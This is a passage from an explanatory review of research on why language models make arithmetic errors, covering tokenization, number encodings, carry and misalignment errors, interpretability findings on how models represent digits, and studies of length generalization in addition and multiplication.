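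Even when the question was a picture, the models in this experiment wrote their answers in ordinary number tokens, so a tokenizer that groups digits awkwardly could still have caused errors. That can't explain the errors of models that write one digit at a time, such as the Qwen models. The experiment also tested multiplication, while the best evidence that tokenization causes errors comes from addition. Multiplication has another source of error in its middle columns, where many digit products must be added, and regrouping the digits doesn't make that any easier.

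Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100. Balter and colleagues extended the range for it, and it began to fail only at around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour for each form of the question, while the others took minutes. It most likely succeeded by writing out its working at length.

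*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, names tokenization as one of four structural causes of poor arithmetic. The other three are how a model represents each token's position, how it converts tokens into lists of numbers, and what its training text contains. An account with several causes fits the experiments above better than one with a single cause.

### One token for a whole number

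Some researchers want to avoid splitting numbers at all. Giving every possible number its own token would require an endless list of tokens, so they use one general "number" token and write the value into its embedding, which is the list of numbers a model turns each token into before its layers process it.

It is difficult to represent numbers in a form that a network can calculate with. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) examined two earlier attempts in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. One, xVal, multiplies the embedding by the number's value. It must fit all values between −5 and 5, which leaves too little precision for long numbers.

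The other, FoNE, works like a set of clock hands. One hand makes a full turn every 10, the next every 100, and so on. In mathematical terms, the hand for 10 places a number x at

F(x) = e^(2πix/10)

and for two numbers F(x + y) = F(x) × F(y), so adding the numbers only means adding the angles. For 7 + 5, the first hand moves seven tenths of a turn and then another five tenths, which leaves it pointing at 2. The hand for 100 moves to 12 in the same way. No carry has to pass from one hand to the next.

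Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues show that a network has to recover the digits from the angles, compute the column products and carries, and turn the result back into angles.

Their own encoding, BitTokens, uses the format in which computers normally store decimal numbers, with 64 binary digits, or bits: one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. Each bit gets its own place in the embedding. Single bits are easy to calculate with, since the product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1. The model predicts all the bits of a number at once when it answers with one.

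The researchers trained small models the size of GPT-2 from scratch on web text and 30 million examples of each numerical task. With BitTokens, the models were nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers with up to 15 significant digits. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and xVal did badly on every task. Among the ordinary schemes, splitting numbers into single digits again worked better than splitting them into groups of up to three.

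The models did this in a single pass through their layers, which is further evidence that a fixed number of layers can be enough. But the result covers only rounded answers. The format holds 15 to 17 significant digits, so it can't store the exact 18-digit product that ChatGPT got wrong in Fortnow's test.

BitTokens did worse than ordinary tokens at averaging a list of numbers. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model using BitTokens must produce the whole answer in one step, while a model that writes its answer digit by digit can keep calculating as it goes. All the encodings had trouble with powers and standard deviations. Nobody has yet shown that BitTokens work in a large general-purpose model, which would also have to recognise numbers in messy text and decide how many decimals to print.

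*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three alternatives to byte-pair encoding: retraining a model to use different digit groups, special encodings that give a number one token, and models that read raw bytes. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than the ordinary tokenizer.

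The small models with BitTokens kept their ability to predict ordinary text, so a loss of language skill may not be inevitable. But predicting web text at the scale of GPT-2 is much easier than doing everything people now expect of a language model. A developer who changes the tokenizer also has to train or adapt the whole model to it.

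## Which mistakes do models make when they answer directly, and why?

The most detailed evidence on recent commercial models comes from the long additions that Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, set them. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, which makes 10,000 sums for each model. They tested Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google. (The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short program, so its results belong with tool use.)

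Most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer, though a model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The researchers tried other wordings of the question, but none raised accuracy significantly.

These may not all have been direct answers, although the prompt suggests they were. The paper calls the models "frontier reasoning models" but doesn't give any reasoning settings or say whether they wrote hidden working before they replied. Many of the errors look like those of a model that writes the leading digits before it has worked out the carries. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models did little column-by-column working. All three companies have since released newer models, so the scores describe models from 2024 and 2025, not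 the current ones.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two descriptions. One is a misalignment error, where the answer matches the sum you get by shifting one of the numbers by one or more places. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

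A close carry error is a digit that is wrong by one because the column to its right came to exactly 9 or 10 and the model misjudged the carry. In 4,738 + 2,265, the hundreds column comes to 10, including the carry from the tens, so the thousands digit should be 7 and a 6 would be a close carry error. If the second number were 2,261, the hundreds column would come to 9 and the thousands digit should be 6, so a 7 would be a close carry error too. The researchers classified each answer by its first wrong digit from the left, since the model wrote the digits in that order.

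| Model | Errors that fit either description | Digits per token | Usual shift in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the description of a close carry error, 8,081 fit only that of a misalignment, and 543 fit both. Together, these make up more than a quarter of all the models' answers. Some of the other errors were "runaway" answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

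These labels describe the answers but don't by themselves establish a cause. In the column to the right of the error, totals of 9 and 10 were much more common than any others. If models simply tended to miss by one, that column could have any total, so how close it is to a carry clearly matters.

The size of the shifts suggests that these errors are related to tokens. In five of the six models, the usual shift is one token, which is one place for the models that read single digits and three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 has no single usual shift, but it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, most clearly on long numbers. This also suggests a link to tokens, since only numbers of those lengths divide evenly into three-digit tokens, with no shorter token at the end. The misalignment rate of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rises and falls in a three-digit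 cycle, while the models that read single digits show no such pattern. However, the single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may help a model keep its place, perhaps because there are fewer to count, and a short token at the end may undo part of that benefit.

Close carry errors follow a simpler rule. About one column in five produces a close carry, so longer sums contain more of them. The researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries, which were typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many the model got right before its first carry error. If a model has the same chance p of error at every close carry, whatever happened earlier, then the probability of exactly i correct ones before the first error is

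p(1 − p)^i

For each model they set p so that the predicted failure rate matched the observed one, then compared the predicted and observed positions of the errors. The predictions were often close, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, towards the units end of the number.

The comparison leaves out sums on which the model made a different kind of error, so it supports only the idea that carry errors are independent. It doesn't show that (1 − p)^n describes accuracy on long sums in general, and there is little reason to think it does for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly fail by misalignment.

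### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose that models make carry errors because, to work out the carry into a digit, they use only the column immediately to its right.

For 4,738 + 2,265, such a model starts with the thousands, where 4 + 2 = 6. The next column has 7 + 2 = 9, which doesn't produce a carry by itself. The model doesn't use the tens or units at this step, so it misses the carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens, and it writes 6 instead of 7. The paper introduces the idea this way, with the shorter example 147 + 255. In its formal version, however, the model chooses at random between a carry and no carry when the next column adds up to 9, so it should also add carries that don't exist.

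The researchers tested this on three models that write one digit per token. They used 100 sums of three-digit numbers for each type of carry and measured how often the first digit of the answer was right:

| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry anywhere | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
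| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Exactly 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The errors fall where the explanation predicts, and they go in both directions. But the models scored higher than a strict one-column limit would allow. A model with no information about the units could not tell the last two types apart, so it would write the higher digit equally often in both, and its two scores would add up to about 100%. Mistral-7B's add up to 148% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%, so some information about the units must reach the first digit, even if it is unreliable.

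The researchers also looked for that information inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity off a model's internal values, and applied them as the model writes the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the coming tens digit much better than the units digit, where their accuracy stayed below 24%. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the units. But guessing would give about 10%, so a weak trace of the units may well be present.

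The paper's rule predicts that a model will get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums. That figure is calculated as if all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, were equally common. But two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and correcting for this lowers the prediction to 95%. Mistral-7B scored 94.0% and Gemma-2-2B 92.2% without examples in the prompt, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, so the rule isn't quite the upper limit described in the paper.

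It better explains why models struggle to add many numbers at once. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so a column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the carry into the next column uncertain. The predicted accuracy for the first digit is 88% with four numbers and 55.5% with ten. The models' accuracy roughly follows these predictions at first, but is lower than predicted from about eight numbers on.

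Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it made no errors on the first digit in any of the five groups. The problem returns when the answer needs two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 = 9, and changes the last digit of the first token. On 100 sums like this, the larger Llama-3-70B got that digit right 48% of the time, compared with 79% when there were no carries. Singh and Strouse had found the same weakness in GPT-3.5, where most of the errors that remained with well-placed commas were in the last digit of a token.

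The strongest evidence for a lookahead comes from an intervention in Gemma-2-9B. Earlier work had linked certain neurons to the tens digit. The researchers ran sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and replaced the values of those neurons with values from sums like 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. Since changing the neurons changed the answer, the experiment shows that the next column causally influences the current digit in this model. It doesn't rule out influence from columns further to the right.

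### A carry as an imprecise estimate

A model that roughly estimates everything to the right of a column would produce the same pattern and be right more often than a coin toss. The "noisy quantisation" model in *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is based on this idea.

They start from a quantity called the carry potential, written Φ. To find it for the thousands column of 4,738 + 2,265, put a decimal point after the thousands and add what is left: 0.738 + 0.265 = 1.003. The definition reaches the same number through the digit sums of the columns to the right, without any carries:

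Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column, r₂ is that of the column after it, and so on. The hundreds and the tens each add up to 9 and the units to 13, so Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry, which is 1 here. With 2,261 as the second number, Φ is 0.999 and the carry is 0. The two sums have different leading digits, although their Φ values differ by only 0.004.

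The proposal is that a model works with Φ plus some random noise, and then rounds down. If the noise pushes the value across a whole number, the carry is wrong by one. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ, the probability of this is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the risk of losing a carry and the second the risk of adding a false one.

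With σ = 0.05, the sum 4,738 + 2,265 has a potential of 1.003, which gives an error rate of about 48%. A potential of 0.95 gives 16%, 0.90 gives 2%, and 0.5 gives practically zero. The value of σ comes from harder sums than this one, so these percentages only illustrate how the formula behaves.

Wen and colleagues estimated σ from 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes one digit per token. They told it to output only a number, set the temperature to zero, and stopped it at the first wrong digit so that one error could not cause others. The model's error rate was high when Φ was near a whole number and low when Φ was halfway between two whole numbers. Of the errors they classified at one position in the answer, about 93% were off by one. With σ at about 0.05, the formula accounts for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors (R² = 0.80),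 which is a good fit given that σ is its only adjustable number.

The fit was somewhat looser for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with R² of at least 0.70 and σ of about 0.05 and 0.07. In Qwen3-4B the noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

This account fits the results that the one-column rule can't explain. In 246 + 155 the potential for the hundreds is 1.01, and in 256 + 142 it is 0.98. A rough estimate would often, but not always, fall on the right side of 1, which is consistent with the scores of Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models. The account also fits the errors of the commercial models. When a model adds two numbers, a column total of 9 or 10 means that the potential is within about 0.1 of 1, so a "close carry" is a case where the potential is close to 1. However, nobody outside the companies can measure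 the potential inside GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, and the fits come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for the potential in Qwen3-4B itself. They trained two probes on its final layer, one to read the digit sum of the current column and one to read the carry. The answer digit calculated from these two readings was right 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when they replaced the digit-sum reading with the true sum, and to 96.0% when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry instead, so the carry is the weaker part of the model's calculation.

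Another version of the method, which overrode the model only where its digit clearly disagreed with both readings, raised the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Wen and colleagues take this to confirm that the model still holds the right information when it writes a wrong digit. That may be too strong, because their probes are small neural networks that learned from correct answers and could do part of the calculation themselves.

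To test causation, the researchers shifted the final layer's values along the line between typical states with a carry of 1 and typical states with a carry of 2, and the output digit changed from 4 to 5 or back. A shift this close to the output could change the digit under almost any theory, so the stronger evidence is that states near the boundary needed a smaller shift than states far from it. However, the paper shows this in detail for only a few samples.

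### Circles, spirals and rules of thumb

A model can only estimate a carry from digits if its internal values contain digits. Llama 3 8B reads 375 as a single token, so it might not represent the digits separately. To test this, Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that map each digit to one of ten positions on a circle. On numbers up to 2,000 that were not used to train the probes, they recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Similar probes for other bases mostly scored below 20%, except in base 5, and probes for the number's value as a whole scored less than 1%.

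One experiment tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles by giving it questions such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit's position halfway around its circle, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer only 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. An edit that assumed numbers lie along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. So the circles have some causal role in Llama 3 8B, but much of the model's information about a number must also be stored elsewhere. The evidence for Mistral-7B comes only from probes.

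If models work with each digit separately, that would also explain the size of some errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831. If it worked with the value as a whole, small errors should be the most common.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a richer code for the numbers from 0 to 99. Each number has a position along a line, which gives its approximate size, and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle for 10 gives the last digit, and the circle for 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the code a generalised helix. It resembles the clock hands of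 the FoNE encoding, but the models learned it in training instead of being given it.

As with FoNE, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. In GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Razeghi and colleagues had tested on rare numbers, the researchers traced how this happens:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, copy both helices to the last token. Most of them are in layers 9 to 14.
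3. Layers 14 to 18 combine the two into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the probabilities for the answer.

The causal evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on one sum, inserted internal values from a second sum, and measured how far this moved the output towards the second sum's answer. Values rebuilt from the helix alone had an effect of 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the complete original values and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of them. Removing the helix hurt performance about as much as removing all the values at that point. The researchers also found helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but traced the individual steps only in GPT-J.

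The statistical summary worked better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5, division and simple equations, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. The study also covers only numbers that fit into one token. When a number takes up several tokens, a carry still has to pass from one token to the next.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at single neurons and found a less orderly mechanism. One neuron in Llama 3 8B activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of all the answers in that range. Others respond when a number falls within a certain range, or when the two numbers share a pattern, such as both being odd. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics",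 as distinct from a proper algorithm or memorised sums.

Here too the evidence is causal. Llama 3 8B could still do the arithmetic when the researchers replaced the values of all but about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer with averages. They classified 91% of the important neurons as recognisable types of heuristics, and they report similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every problem had a single-token answer, which for Llama 3 8B meant numbers up to 1,000.

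The two papers both study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B but disagree about whether to call what they found an "algorithm". Their findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a range of results uses something like the line of the helix, and one that responds to odd numbers uses something like the circle for 2. The helix may describe how the numbers are laid out, and the heuristics may describe how individual neurons use that layout. Either mechanism can be accurate on small numbers without being the school method, which works on numbers of any length.

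A model may use different mechanisms for numbers of different lengths, even though the steps of long addition are the same for all of them. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, covering all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. They patched one attention head at a time to measure which heads mattered for each combination. The important heads differed a great deal between three groups: sums of two equally long numbers, sums with a one-digit number, and all others.

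The authors call their evidence preliminary, and different heads could in principle implement the same method. Gemma-2-2B was also more accurate when the longer number came first, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Similarly, when most of the commercial models give misaligned answers, they nearly always treat the first number as the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest that the models learned this pattern from text in which people usually write the longer number first.

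### Multiplication errors have another shape

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so the noise that disturbs carries might explain its errors too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in *Close enough?* (2026) on 16,991 problems, from one-digit times one-digit up to three-digit times four-digit. They included every pair of one- or two-digit numbers without a leading zero and random samples of the larger problems. The five models had at most a few billion parameters and could output only ten tokens, too few to write out their working.

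The explanation did not extend to two-digit by two-digit problems in Qwen3.5-2B. The best fit of the noisy quantisation formula had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted the error rate worse than a flat line at the average would. Errors occurred at all values of the carry potential instead of clustering near whole numbers.

The authors suspect that multiplication mixes too many intermediate results. The potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but reaches about 17 in 99 × 99. Accuracy was still highest on products that needed no carries. Wrong answers were roughly the right size, off by an average of 1.1% in Qwen3.5-2B.

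Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, meaning both were odd or both were even. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, for instance, if the model got the 9 wrong, it would probably write 1, 3, 5 or 7. Random wrong digits would match the correct digit's parity only about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share it.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
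|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The parity of the tens digit depends on two digit products and the carry from the units, so a model can't get it directly from the question. Qwen3.5-2B must therefore have done part of the calculation correctly even when it wrote the wrong digit. The units column is weaker evidence because three quarters of all products are even, so a model that tends to write even digits there will often match the parity by chance.

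The errors in the highest columns looked more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column 64% were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column 85% were, though only the largest problems have digits there.

The parity pattern is strong in one model, weaker in two of its relatives and absent in the other two families. Llama-3.2-3B groups digits into threes, which might hide the pattern, but it still didn't appear when the digits were separated with spaces. Gemma-4-E2B reads single digits and doesn't show it either. Both models got most of the products wrong, and Bolton and colleagues point out that near-random answers would hide any structure. But low accuracy alone doesn't remove the pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. The pattern also doesn't make a model more accurate,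 since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right.

A number code with a separate circle for odd and even would explain the result if noise blurred that circle less than the circle for 10. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so this remains a hypothesis. They propose testing it by copying the models' internal values between problems with odd answers and problems with even answers.

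## Why does training on many examples not teach the general procedure?

A child who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can also use it on six-digit numbers, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Researchers test models in the same way, by training them on problems up to a certain length and then giving them longer ones. Success on the longer problems, called length generalization, is good evidence that the model has learned a procedure and not just something that works for the lengths it was trained on.

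### GPT-3 and 1.8 million multiplications

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes multiplication as a computation graph, in which each value is a point with arrows to the values that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the starting points are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry makes 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The length of the longest path through the graph is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Dividing the number of points by that length gives the average parallelism, which measures how much has to happen side by side.

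The researchers first tested OpenAI's models without further training. With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT solved 55% of three-digit by three-digit problems and GPT-4 solved 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew and as average parallelism rose. They used a temperature of 1, so random choices of digits may have caused some of the errors, as in Loeber's tests of GPT-4, but sampling can hardly explain the fall towards zero.

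To test whether these models had seen too few multiplications, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million. These covered nearly every problem up to three by three digits and four by two digits, except for a tenth held out for validation and another tenth for testing. They fine-tuned a separate copy on text that also spelled out each digit product, carry and partial sum.

| Training text | Largest problems in training | Unseen problems of the trained sizes | Larger problems |
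|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits | Near perfect | Sharp drop |
| Question, written steps, answer | 3 × 2 digits | Near perfect | Failure, apart from some correct answers |

The second row is more surprising. The training text showed GPT-3 exactly how to multiply, and GPT-3 could write out the steps for new problems of the same size, but it could not extend them to larger ones.

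Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. To look for it, the researchers kept training for 60 passes through the plain examples ($50,000) and 40 passes through the examples with steps ($40,000). Accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

They also checked whether tokenization was the cause by training GPT2-XL, a much smaller model, from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four digits, with one token per digit. It failed even on three-digit by three-digit problems, which were well within its training range.

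### Right answers without the procedure

A model can get part of a product right without doing long multiplication. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a few digits of the question reveal about one digit of the answer. Their measure, relative information gain, is

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the question digits X are known. A value of 0 means that X tells nothing about Y, and a value of 1 means that X settles it. For three-digit by three-digit problems:

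| Digit of the product | Known digits of the question | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Last digit of each number | 1.00 |
| First | First digit of each number | 0.79 |
| Next to last | Last digit of each number | 0.10 |
| Second | First digit of each number | 0.09 |

OpenAI's models got the outer digits of the product right much more often than the whole product, as the measure predicts. ChatGPT had shown the same pattern in Fortnow's example.

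Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the parts of each test calculation had appeared in the training data. Those parts were more common in problems that GPT-3 got right than in problems it got wrong. The researchers infer that the model matches parts of calculations it has seen instead of applying general rules. But the evidence is a correlation, and the common parts may also be easier.

Their analysis of the written steps can also be interpreted in more than one way. Wrong values that followed correctly from an earlier mistake usually outnumbered new mistakes, so the researchers conclude that the models can do single steps but can't combine them. But one early mistake makes every value that depends on it wrong, even if the model follows the procedure perfectly from then on.

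Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% came after working that contained at least one error. The researchers suggest that many of these products may have been in GPT-3's training data. That seems doubtful for a set of 810,000 problems, given how few three-digit sums OpenAI had found in that data. GPT-3 may have produced some answers without relying on the steps it wrote. Some of the "errors" may also be harmless, because the researchers counted any value that wasn't in the expected graph as wrong.

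### Is the failure built into transformers?

Dziri and colleagues argue that transformers could be "inherently limited" in tasks that combine many steps. They support this with a calculation that extends the formula (1 − p)^n by allowing for recovery. Let p be the chance of an error at each step, and c the chance that a calculation that has gone wrong comes right again at the next step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

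sₙ ≤ (1 − p − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + p). With p = 1% and c = 0.1%, it is about 9%.

The result depends on c being much smaller than p. Dziri and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a wrong intermediate value can lead to the right answer only by luck. That is true when nobody checks the calculation. If a model corrected one mistake in ten at each step, c would be 10% and the limit would rise to 91%.

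The size of p also matters, and better training can reduce it. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers requires 400 single-digit products. A model that can't recover from errors would get all of them right about 2% of the time if p is 1%, but 96% of the time if p is 0.01%. The calculation shows that errors accumulate, but it doesn't establish a minimum error rate for transformers.

The experiments are also limited in scope, since they show only that this training did not teach this model a general procedure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, so they could not change its tokenizer or the way it represents positions. They wrote the digits in the usual order and used one layout for the steps, the best of several they had tried. They acknowledge that other layouts might work better and that they lacked the money to go further. They estimate that fine-tuning GPT-3 on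 all problems up to five by five digits would have cost $12 million, or $700 million with written steps.

They also blame the way language models generate text one token at a time. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) gives some evidence against that. Its author, Eran Malach, trained a simple network without a transformer's attention mechanism to predict the next token in four-digit multiplications, with the steps written out in more detail than in earlier work. On four-digit problems it had not seen, the network did as well as a much larger fine-tuned transformer and better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the setup made the task easier, for example by using special tokens for pairs of digits such as "3×5", and the test problems were no longer than those in training. The result therefore shows how well a model can learn the steps for problems of one size,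 but not whether it could extend them to longer ones.

### Fifty million calculations

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) wanted to show in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* that language models can do exact arithmetic. They trained the MathGLM models from scratch on 50 million calculations with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and percentages. The largest has 2 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

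MathGLM's training text breaks long expressions into single operations, so 7 × 6 × 4 becomes 42 × 4 and then 168, but it does not break up the operations themselves. When given 8,757,755 × 907,644, MathGLM writes the correct answer, 7,948,923,779,220, without intermediate steps.

On expressions that mix several operations, the largest model scored 93.03%, compared with 18.84% for GPT-4. Accuracy rose with size among models trained on the same amount of data. The project's code page, *Official Pytorch Implementation for MathGLM*, gives 61.21% for 10 million parameters, 70.28% for 100 million and 89.57% for 500 million.

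Yang and colleagues describe the accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic as "almost 100%", but a score of 93.03% means that about one answer in fourteen is wrong. Bai and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter model levels off at 95% on multiplication. One of the paper's own sample answers has a wrong digit in the middle. MathGLM gives 386 to the fifth power as 8,569,125,814,176, but the correct result is 8,569,125,894,176. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that the results came closer to showing the opposite of what the paper's title claims.

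MathGLM was not a test of length generalization either, because its training included the longer numbers. Yang and colleagues trained it first on numbers of up to five digits and then on another 50,000 examples with numbers of 5 to 12 digits. The second batch was tiny compared with the first, which suggests that some of what the model had learned about short numbers carried over. But a model that had learned the general procedure would not have needed the second batch.

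### One digit beyond the training range

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Each step of column addition combines two digits with a carry of 0 or 1, and all 200 possible combinations occur in these sums. If the model fails on three-digit sums, the reason can't be that one of these steps was missing from its training data.

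Shintani also shows why a random test set can mislead. He set aside a random fifth of the two-digit sums, and a lookup table built from the digit steps in the rest answered every held-out sum correctly. A high score on unseen problems of the size a model was trained on is therefore little evidence that it can solve longer ones.

The first obstacle was the layout. The training sums were written like 49+07=056. When Shintani padded the same sums with zeros to look like three-digit problems, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08%. The model had learned a separate embedding for each position in the text. The third character was always a plus sign in training, but in the new layout it was the units digit of the first number.

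When the training data included both layouts, accuracy rose to 44% on the longer layout but fell to 59% on the original. The model still solved none of the genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds.

The next problem was that a model could learn the wrong rule for the hundreds digit. The largest sum in training is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it always equals the carry from the tens. A model that only copies the carry into this digit gets it right on every training example, but on 241 + 320 = 561 it will write 0 instead of 5. More examples of the same kind can't correct this mistake, because copying the carry and adding correctly give the same hundreds digit on all of them.

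Shintani tested this by adding examples aimed at the hundreds digit. After training on them, the model favored the true digit over the carry, but the same amount of ordinary extra data did not have this effect. Even with the targeted examples, the model got only 2.5% to 4.5% of complete three-digit sums right, depending on the carries, because it now made errors in the lower digits.

Further examples taught the model to combine the correct lower digits with the correct upper ones. They raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for an equal amount of other data. In a two-layer version, nearly all of the remaining errors in answers with correct upper digits were in the tens digit. The model tended to make this digit too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did. Examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest group, sums with a four-digit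 answer, from 66.4% to 82.2%.

Each improvement needed training data designed for a particular mistake, and the model still got nearly a fifth of the hardest sums wrong when the numbers were only one digit longer than at the start. The networks are tiny, so larger ones may fail in a different order. Even so, the hundreds digit shows the general problem most clearly. Training rewards any rule that fits the examples, including rules that fail one digit later.

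### Marking each digit's column

Researchers have had more success with longer additions when they change how numbers are written or encoded. One change is to write the units digit first. Lee and colleagues showed that the model then needs only two digits and the latest carry for each digit of the answer.

To write the 37th digit of a sum, a model must locate the 37th digit of each number, and a model trained only on short numbers has never had to do this. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, found that standard transformers struggled with long additions even when the digits were written in reverse order and the models were trained on millions of examples. They suspected that lining up the columns was harder for the models than adding the digits.

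Position hints deal with this by labelling each digit. With the digits reversed, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes

a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9

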